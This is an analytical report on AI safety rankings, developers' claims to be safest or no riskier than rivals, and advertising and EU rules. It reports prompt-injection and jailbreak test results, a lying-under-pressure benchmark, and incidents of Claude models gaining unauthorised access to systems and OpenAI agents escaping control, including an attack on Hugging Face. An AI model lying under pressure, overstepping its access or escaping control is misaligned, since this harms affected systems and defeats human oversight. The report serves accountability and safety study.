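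Mistral had the worst average on all four benchmark sets. Its business model may explain some of this, because a developer that expects customers to add their own filters may train its model to refuse less. But Mistral's model was also the worst on MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model lie, and businesses would find lies much harder to filter out than requests for weapons.

The case for the index's approach is that a business's controls protect only its own service. They don't restrict a criminal who downloads the same model and removes its safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. A developer that releases weights therefore has more reason to test thoroughly first, and Mistral got an F for risk assessment.

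Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open models did worst in a new comparison of how models behave as agents. This outside evidence suggests the low grades aren't just a product of the institute's criteria. It doesn't show whether the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, which the index isn't designed to measure.

### Disclosure, written policy and actual safety

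Google DeepMind is close behind OpenAI in the index, but its model did far worse than OpenAI's in the jailbreak tests announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises businesses to treat the index as a guide to how vendors govern themselves, and to ask for current test results and incident procedures before buying.

Companies don't always follow their own policies. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% each for the whistleblower protections in its framework and its commitments on publishing information about risks. They also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising to share evaluation results. The index's reviewers found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

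Conversely, a company can do more than it discloses. Companies rarely publish details of how they protect their models from theft, so the institute left this protection out of its indicators. A company may also have legal reasons to promise little. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and specific promises are easier to violate than vague ones.

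Reviewers have to decide what missing evidence means. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some panellists found little to evaluate on governance, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F. The grade is fair because these companies haven't shown they are accountable, but it is weak evidence that they mistreat employees who raise concerns.

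### Weighing the reviewers' and publisher's views

The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation, and its website lists the index next to projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. A company that rejects the proposal loses credit even if its models are safe. This probably has little effect on the overall score, because the indicator is one of ten in one of six domains.

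Several reviewers also hold strong public views. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page for the index, David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the index's indicators covers how companies behave in debates about regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or whether one harsh grader lowered a company's grade.

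A panel's strong views are more likely to lower the grades overall than to change the order of the companies. A panel that thinks nobody has a credible plan for controlling advanced AI will mark every company down for existential safety, and six of the nine companies got an F in that domain. Without it, the average of the letter grades rises from 2.55 to 2.80 for Anthropic and from 1.05 to 1.26 for Meta, but no company changes rank. Someone less worried about existential risk could therefore accept the ranking but reject the conclusion that even the best company deserves only a C+.

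SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but this is only partly independent support for the institute's ranking. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although the institute's own panel did the grading. Without that domain, the letter grades still average 2.52 for Anthropic, 2.06 for OpenAI and 1.94 for Google DeepMind.

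## Judging claims to be the safest or the only safe developer

In the AI Safety Index, a panel of seven gave Anthropic the highest average grade of nine companies, based on evidence gathered up to June 2026. That finding is narrower than a claim to be the safest AI developer, which a company ranked first may be tempted to make. A claim to be safer than one or more rivals is a superiority claim, and a claim that only one developer or model has some safety property is an exclusivity claim. Each has two forms, shown here with invented examples.

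| Form | Example | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than a named rival | "Our model resists jailbreaks better than theirs" | A fair comparison with that rival on the property claimed |
| Safest of all | "The safest AI model" | A fair comparison with every rival, using a definition of safety that covers the risks readers care about |
| The only one with a safety property | "The only model that no one has jailbroken" | That its model has the property and every rival's model lacks it |
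| The only one that can be trusted | "The only company that would stop in time" | That it will act well in future and no rival will |

One counterexample is enough to disprove a developer's claim to be the only safe one. In its July tests, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have used the result to claim that it alone had strong safeguards. Neither company could have claimed that its safeguards were unbreakable, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

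A developer's claim to be the safest can be true on one measure but false overall. Chouldechova and colleagues call "superior" an evaluative claim because it depends on whether the measure is a good indicator of what people mean by the word. In the DeepSight comparison of 14 models, no model came first on more than two of nine dimensions, so several developers could each have truthfully claimed to be first on at least one dimension. A model can also come first by luck. If nine equally safe models were given 20 different tests, each would come first on about two of them on average.

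### How many trials "safer" and "safest" require

Suppose model A fails 12 of 400 trials (3%) and model B fails 20 of 400 (5%). The difference is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or about 1.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about −0.7 to 4.7 points. The interval includes zero, so A's developer hasn't shown that its model is safer. The two models could be equally safe, or B could be slightly safer.

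With 4,000 trials each and the same failure rates, the interval narrows to between 1.1 and 2.9 points. A is then safer on this test, as long as the test measures what it is supposed to. A developer would need about 1,500 trials per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference this large.

To show that it is the safest of nine developers, developer A must prove its lead over each of the other eight. If it has an 80% chance of doing so in each comparison and the comparisons are independent, its chance of proving all eight leads is only 17% (0.8⁸). The real chance would be somewhat higher because A's own results count in every comparison. A would need up to about 2,900 trials per model to raise the overall chance to 80%.

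Comparing only the best and worst performers makes it easy to find a difference that isn't there. If nine models all had a true failure rate of 4% and each was tested 400 times, the best would typically score about 2.5% and the worst about 5.5%. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about 0.3 to 5.7 points, which excludes zero, so the best model would appear safer than the worst even though all nine are equally safe.

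A "safest" claim also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. According to its list of releases, Sonnet 5.5 followed on September 28 and Haiku 5.5 on October 7. It released two more models on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If eight rivals each released one model a month, a new and untested competitor would appear about every four days. If each new model had a 10% chance of being safer than the current leader, the leader's claim would have a 43% chance of still being true after one month and an 8% chance after three. A developer should therefore date the comparison and list the models it covered.

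### When there is no evidence about a rival

Developers often publish too little for a rival to make these comparisons. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that no public information was found for 64% of the 2025 AI Agent Index's safety-related entries on browser agents, 63% on business agents and 43% on chat agents. A company claiming to have the only safe browser agent would in most cases have nothing to compare its own tests with.

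A claim to be the only developer that publishes a certain kind of safety document is easier to check, because a reader only has to look for similar documents from other developers. Four of the index's 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. These agents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so none of the three could truthfully have claimed to be the only developer to publish such a card.

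Missing safety results are only weak evidence that an agent is unsafe. Suppose half of all agents are unsafe, and developers publish safety results for 25% of the safe ones and 8% of the unsafe ones. They would publish results for about 17% of agents overall, roughly the share the index found. Learning that a developer had published none would raise the probability that its agent was unsafe from 50% to only 55%. A hospital might still refuse to buy that agent, because it can reasonably expect a seller to supply evidence, but a competitor couldn't use the missing results to call the agent dangerous.

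Comparing developers by incident counts can penalise the company that discloses more, since a company that never looked for incidents would report none. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, a web page that also links to later announcements, mentions three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which the company reported on July 30, 2026. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents of losing control of agents in testing by mid-November, according to the state complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These figures don't show that OpenAI's testing is nine times as dangerous, because the companies may have run different numbers of tests, defined an incident differently or searched their records with different care.

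### Developers' claims in their own words

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said it suspected the model was "the best-aligned frontier model by any developer". This is a claim to be the safest in one respect, alignment, so it requires a comparison with every other frontier developer's best model. Anthropic gave it as an opinion and hadn't proved it. Mowshowitz agreed in *Claude Opus 4.5*, but he also complained that Google's account of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro was brief and left out results, so his agreement couldn't rest on a full comparison of published evidence.

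In the same post, Anthropic wrote without hedging that Opus 4.5 was "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model". A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page. This claim is much easier to check because it covers one property and came with a chart. But it only compares the model with others. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, pointed out that single attacks still worked about one time in 20, and that an attacker with ten tries succeeded about a third of the time. A company choosing a model to read email from strangers needs to know those success rates as well as the ranking.

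Anthropic limited its claims more carefully in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls the new model "our most aligned model to date", which compares it only with other Claude models. That claim was based partly on how well the model follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's own document on how its models should behave. This is a sensible way to compare Claude models, but it would favour them over rivals that were never trained to follow the constitution. In the system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 "cooperates with misuse less than any other model we tested". Limiting the claim to tested models makes it checkable, provided that readers can see which models Anthropic tested and how.

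Google made a similarly limited claim in November 2025, when it called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet". A developer can usually support such a claim from its own records. The claim shows progress but not how the developer compares with its rivals, because a developer that starts far behind can improve with every release and still be last.

In February 2026, after agreeing to supply AI to the US Department of War for classified work, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which claims "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". To prove this, OpenAI would have to know the terms of every earlier classified agreement, and outsiders generally can't read those terms. Later, the post makes a similar comparison with earlier agreements, including Anthropic's original contract, but qualifies it with "based on what we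 know".

The comparison also depends on what counts as a guardrail. OpenAI lists three prohibited uses against the two that Anthropic had named publicly, and says it will keep control of its own filters and run the models only in the cloud. Those are real protections, but a longer list doesn't show that the agreement prevents more harm. Two days later, OpenAI added contract language that explicitly prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought data. The added text may have strengthened the agreement, but it also shows the original wording left room for doubt about one of the three uses. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's agreement contained several named protections, but it isn't enough to rank all classified agreements.

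In October 2026, OpenAI answered lawsuits over ChatGPT's effect on young people by citing "industry-leading age-specific protections" that "many other AI products lack" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't claim to be the only developer with such protections, and it could support "many" by listing products without parental controls or break reminders. To support "industry-leading", it would have to compare rates of harmful conversations on ChatGPT and its main competitors, because a feature protects teenagers only if they encounter it and it changes what happens.

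### Claims based on motive or company structure

Some developers ask for trust because of how they are organised. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which it says has to balance shareholders' financial interests with benefit to the wider public. This can't support a claim to be the only safe developer, because OpenAI Group PBC has the same legal form. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a member of the public harmed by a model can't enforce it.

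Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced that its business model kept safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures" because it wouldn't sell products before building superintelligence. A company without customers avoids the pressure to release a model before its rivals. But its investors still expect a return, and avoiding one source of pressure doesn't show that its eventual system will be safe.

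A reader can judge such claims by checking who can stop a release, who can dismiss that person, and whether anyone has used the power to stop a release when doing so cost the company money. Sincere intentions can change. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause in February 2026, and xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. A claim to be the only trustworthy developer is therefore a forecast of how every company will behave, and no developer has the evidence to make it.

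### Advertising law in the United States and the European Union

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. The amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could cause and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that cites tests must have tests that support the claim.

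The rule doesn't cover puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable customer would take it as fact. "AI you can trust" is probably puffery, but Anthropic's prompt-injection claim isn't, because a test could prove it false. "The safest AI" could be either, depending on the context. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled in Pizza Hut's case against Papa John's that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became misleading once Papa John's ran it with specific comparisons of sauce and dough. By the same reasoning, a court might treat "safest" as a factual claim if a developer prints it above a chart of failure rates.

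Companies can sue competitors for false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. They must show that a false or misleading statement of fact is likely to influence buyers and injure their business. Pizza Hut lost because it hadn't shown that the comparisons affected what people bought. Customers can't sue under this law, so it protects them only when a competitor decides to sue.

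An advertiser that cites tests is easier to challenge. In a 1992 dispute between the motor-oil makers Castrol and Quaker State, another federal appeals court held that if an advertisement says tests prove a product superior, a competitor can win by showing that the tests don't prove it. If the advertisement doesn't cite tests, the competitor has to prove that the claim itself is false. A lawyer might therefore advise an AI developer to claim to be the safest without citing benchmark results, which would give readers less to check. The FTC partly offsets this incentive by requiring advertisers to have evidence before they make a claim.

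EU law places more conditions on advertisements that identify a competitor by name or by implication. Under Directive 2006/114/EC, such a comparison must not mislead or denigrate. It must cover products that meet the same needs and objectively compare features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. In a 2006 case between the supermarket chains Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser may leave the details of the comparison out of the advertisement but must tell people where to find them. Courts can also require the advertiser to supply evidence for a claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient.

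A developer that compared its model with a named rival's on a secret in-house test would struggle to meet the verifiability condition. One that picked the only test on which it led might fail to show that the feature it compared was representative. A general claim such as "our safest model yet" doesn't identify a competitor, so the conditions for comparative advertising wouldn't apply, but the ordinary ban on misleading advertising would.

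### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not misstate how closely they follow their own safety frameworks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert help with a weapon or escaping control.

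This definition excludes most of the claims quoted above, including those about teenagers' safety. The ban also covers only what a developer says about its own models. If a company falsely said that a rival's model could help build a pathogen, the rival would have to rely on other laws. A company that falsely claimed to be the only developer to have solved the problem could fall under the ban, because it would be misrepresenting its own risk.

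The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances." A chief executive who sincerely believed a claim but had no tests to support it might therefore still break the law. California Assembly analysts list this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and it applies only to large frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine for smaller ones that break the ban.

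An objection on the LessWrong page *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This could well happen in interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. It is less likely in formal documents, because the Act requires large developers to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general depends on journalists and whistleblowers to uncover false statements.

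### Enforcement over safety and performance claims

Regulators were already applying ordinary consumer law to AI claims in 2024. That September, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which the state attorney general said was probably inaccurate. To support such a rate with 95% confidence, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises.

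Two months later, the FTC settled with Evolv Technologies over claims that its AI scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The agency alleged that a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv paid no fine either, but had to let some schools cancel their contracts. In December 2024, the FTC also acted against IntelliVision, which had claimed that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC said the company lacked evidence for either claim. This case most resembles a dispute over "the safest model", because IntelliVision was comparing its software with competing products.

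The 2026 cases target a frontier developer and allege more serious harm. On October 14, Iowa, Arizona and six other states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. The states want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the lawsuits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, far more than SB 53's penalties would likely produce.

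California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. It states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI also acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, about three times the number it had disclosed publicly. The company has said that it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. The court has yet to rule on the state's allegations, which concern OpenAI's claims about its own precautions, not a claim to be safer than other developers.

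Xinhua reported that California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each of two defendants, the penalties would total $265,000. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. At that rate, a million recipients would mean up to $2.5 billion per defendant.

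### Whether competition over safety raises standards

Competition can improve safety when buyers bear the risk and can check the result. Anthropic said it works on prompt injection because customers use Claude for critical tasks and want assurance that it can withstand attacks. A business whose agent leaks its files has good reason to switch to a better-protected model, so developers with weaker protection have a reason to catch up. Comparisons also show what is achievable. For example, FAR.AI built its proposed minimum standard entirely from defences that some developers already use.

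When buyers can't check how safe a product is, a company can gain as much from a convincing safety claim as from a safer product, and the claim costs less. Leon Staufer, who led the AI Agent Index, told the University of Cambridge that developers share far more about what their agents can do than about their safety, and called this "a weaker form of safety washing". FAR.AI similarly says that developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared them only with those of their own earlier models.

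Competition does least to prevent harm to people who aren't customers. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected model, and the victims have no say in that choice. Even if two developers compete to build excellent safeguards, an attacker can use a third developer's model, as FAR.AI's $58 estimate for Grok 4.5 illustrates. Buyers' preferences should therefore improve protection against prompt injection and wrong answers, but protection against mass-casualty misuse depends on the weakest widely available model. That model's developer may lose few customers by not strengthening its safeguards.

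## Judging claims to be no riskier than a rival

A developer that can't show its model is the safest can make the more modest claim that releasing it adds little danger, because people can already use a similar model from another company. This becomes a no-worse claim when the developer states a limit, for example that its model fails at most two percentage points more often than the rival's. Several companies also have safety frameworks that can allow them to weaken their own safeguards when a rival's are weak.

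### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are rare and their probability is hard to estimate, so it is often easier to estimate how much a model changes the risk than how large the risk is.

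The answer depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical example, 32% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with help from a new model.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 10% | 22 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 15% | 17 points |
| The company's previous model | 25% | 7 points |
| A rival's current model | 30% | 2 points |

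A developer could truthfully report an increase of 2 points over a rival's model or 22 points over the 2023 baseline. The smaller figure doesn't show that novices are now more than three times as likely to succeed as they were without AI. A baseline set by a rival's model also rises whenever the rival releases something more dangerous, while the 2023 baseline stays fixed.

Other industries rarely measure risk against a competitor's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see an occasional parallel in virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

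### Clauses that refer to rivals' models

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took other developers' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

| Company | Version | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | If a rival lacks equivalent measures, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
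| OpenAI | April 2025 | If a rival lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Security may change if a model isn't "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model" |
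| Microsoft | February 2025 | Assessments consider what a model adds to existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models" |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Thresholds depend on help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools" |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses would have let them reduce safeguards they had already promised. Meta instead built the comparison with other models into its threshold. Read literally, its rule means that if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet the threshold, because the attack could still happen with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the rule.

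OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause when announcing it. It said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism at the time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra on September 1, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

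Anthropic's clause is gone. The company rewrote its framework in February 2026, and the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to a danger that rivals have already created, but it has to disclose more when it does. If it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish:

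- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- any benefits of continuing
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer approve it.

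The new policy also makes some promises to delay development depend on what competitors do. Two of these promises concern models that can automate AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. When Anthropic knew little about its rivals, the old clause kept its safeguards in place by default, whereas the new promises don't require it to delay. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't know enough. A single secretive competitor could prevent the second promise from ever applying.

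The new policy is firmer on other protections. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It presents this as part of a plan it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do.

### What a company must establish before relaxing its safeguards

Williams and colleagues divide a company's decision to relax its safeguards into three steps. The company has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add no meaningful risk. None of the frameworks they studied explains how the company would establish these things.

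Companies struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company might have to rely on system cards and press releases, which can be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. A company that believes a rival's exaggerated claims could lower its safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

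Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. A rival may keep some secret, and the model's answers may not reveal others, such as the removal of dangerous material from the training data. Two companies can also get equal protection from different techniques. Cooperation would help, as it did when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but a rival with weak safeguards has little reason to invite inspection. The company making the comparison also has a reason to underestimate the rival's safeguards, because it saves money if it concludes that they are weaker.

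Whether relaxing safeguards adds risk depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, the argument that a criminal refused by one model will use the other holds only if the criminal knows about the less protected model and can easily switch to it. Someone might know only the more famous product, or lack the computing equipment to run an open-weight model. The two models might also have complementary strengths, so that a criminal could do more with both than with either alone.

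The argument is much weaker for accidents, because the number of people harmed grows with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives dangerous medical advice to one in 100,000 of them each year. A second company's chatbot has better safeguards and 100 million users, and gives such advice to one in a million. Each chatbot affects 100 people a year, for a total of 200. If the second company relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 1,100, even though its chatbot is no riskier per user than the rival's.

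The risk of losing control also adds up across models. If two independent models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the probability that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which would make the combined danger greater than the sum of their separate risks.

Even good public evidence covers only part of this comparison. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests strongly suggest that Grok 4.5 had weaker safeguards than Claude Fable 5, but they don't establish whether Grok could contribute as much to an attack as Fable 5 could, or how many more people would misuse Fable 5 if Anthropic relaxed its filters. Anthropic therefore couldn't have justified relaxing them from the leaderboard alone.

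### Small increases that add up

The companies' stated reason is that strict safeguards achieve less when a similar model lacks them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI argued that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the danger. Williams and colleagues think cost may be another reason, though none of the frameworks gives it as one. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, which a less careful competitor wouldn't have to pay.

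Their main reply is that small increases accumulate. If six companies in turn relax their safeguards, and each raises the total risk by 5%, the total ends up about 34% higher (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34). Each company can truthfully say that it added only 5%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep". Safeguards can also weaken suddenly if one company abandons its own and several others respond at once.

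OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this process but doesn't stop it. If every company made the same promise, the least careful developer would still set the standard, and the others could settle just above it. A fixed baseline gives better protection. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, where it suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023.

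Companies could also all excuse themselves at once by each arguing that its own contribution is small. Williams and colleagues compare them to the operators of five asbestos mines who employ the same worker in turn, where exposure at any two mines is enough to cause cancer. Each operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every one of them liable. The researchers think AI companies could face similar claims. A company that had recognised a danger and later weakened its protection would find it especially hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

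### Weakened promises to pause

Competition has also affected promises to pause development. The AI Safety Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds, Axios reported in July 2026. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. According to Firstpost, the company said it removed this requirement because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability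 to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation hasn't yet arisen.

The other companies have said less. Google DeepMind wrote in its September 2025 framework that some measures protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and OpenAI reasons similarly about rivals' safeguards. Both arguments concern safeguards in general, so they only partly explain a weaker promise to pause. Meta gave no detailed justification in its framework for comparing its models with others.

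Anthropic is right that one company's pause wouldn't stop its competitors, but it would still prevent accidents involving the model held back. A pause would matter most if no rival had a model as capable, which Anthropic accepts in its promise to delay when it has a clear lead. Withdrawing a promise openly also has some merit if the company no longer expects to keep it, since customers and regulators may otherwise rely on it. Critics reply that the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold under competitive pressure. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

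A company can still pause without having promised to. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to do so whenever it thought fit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is evidence that a company can pause despite competition. But outsiders can't tell from a voluntary pause what the company will do next time, and a published rule is meant to let them know.

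### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union allows a stricter kind of comparison. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets developers skip some checks on a "similarly safe or safer model" because a comparable model has already passed them. Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

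A developer makes the comparison separately for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Under Appendix 2.2, its model qualifies if it meets three conditions relative to a "safe reference model":

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
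- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

Under the benchmark condition, greater capability counts as greater danger, so a lower score helps a model pass. A new flagship that clearly outperforms its predecessor would therefore usually fail, while a smaller or cheaper version could pass.

If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluation for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If it qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report for the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't require a public summary of that report for a similarly safe or safer model. The developer still has to assess the risks itself and submit the report, including its reasons for claiming the exemption.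 The public may therefore have the least information about models whose developers justify their safety by comparing them with another model.

The reference model must also have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must also know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for others if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.

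A company that knows a closed rival only through its system card and API has far less information than that. It would have to show sufficient visibility some other way and allow a wide safety margin for what it didn't know. In practice, this requirement makes a company's own earlier models much easier to use as references. It also addresses the main weakness of the competitor clauses, which let a company act on a judgement about a model it can't examine.

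Small increases in risk could still add up to a large one, because neither appendix prevents a developer from using each new model as the reference for the next. If a reference model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped.

The code is more lenient about protecting models from theft. It exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a weaker model, but a model that is weaker overall may still be better at biology, so the comparison should cover each dangerous capability.

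European transport regulators use a related principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues cite it as requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. One manufacturer's progress can therefore raise the standard for the next, whereas a competitor clause lets the weakest developer lower it. "Globally" means that a new railway signalling system can be worse in one respect if it is at least as safe overall. The EU code doesn't let developers balance major risks against each other in this way, so a developer can't make up for giving more help with bioweapons by improving protection from cyberattacks.

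### Testing a no-worse claim

To support a no-worse claim with test results, a developer has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference between the models is probably smaller. Suppose its model fails 5% of trials, the reference model fails 4%, and the margin is 2 percentage points. The observed difference is 1 point, but the true difference could be larger. With *n* trials per model, the one-sided 95% upper limit is:

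0.05 − 0.04 + 1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ *n* + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ *n*)

| Trials per model | Upper limit of the difference | Result with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 points | Fails |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | Fails |
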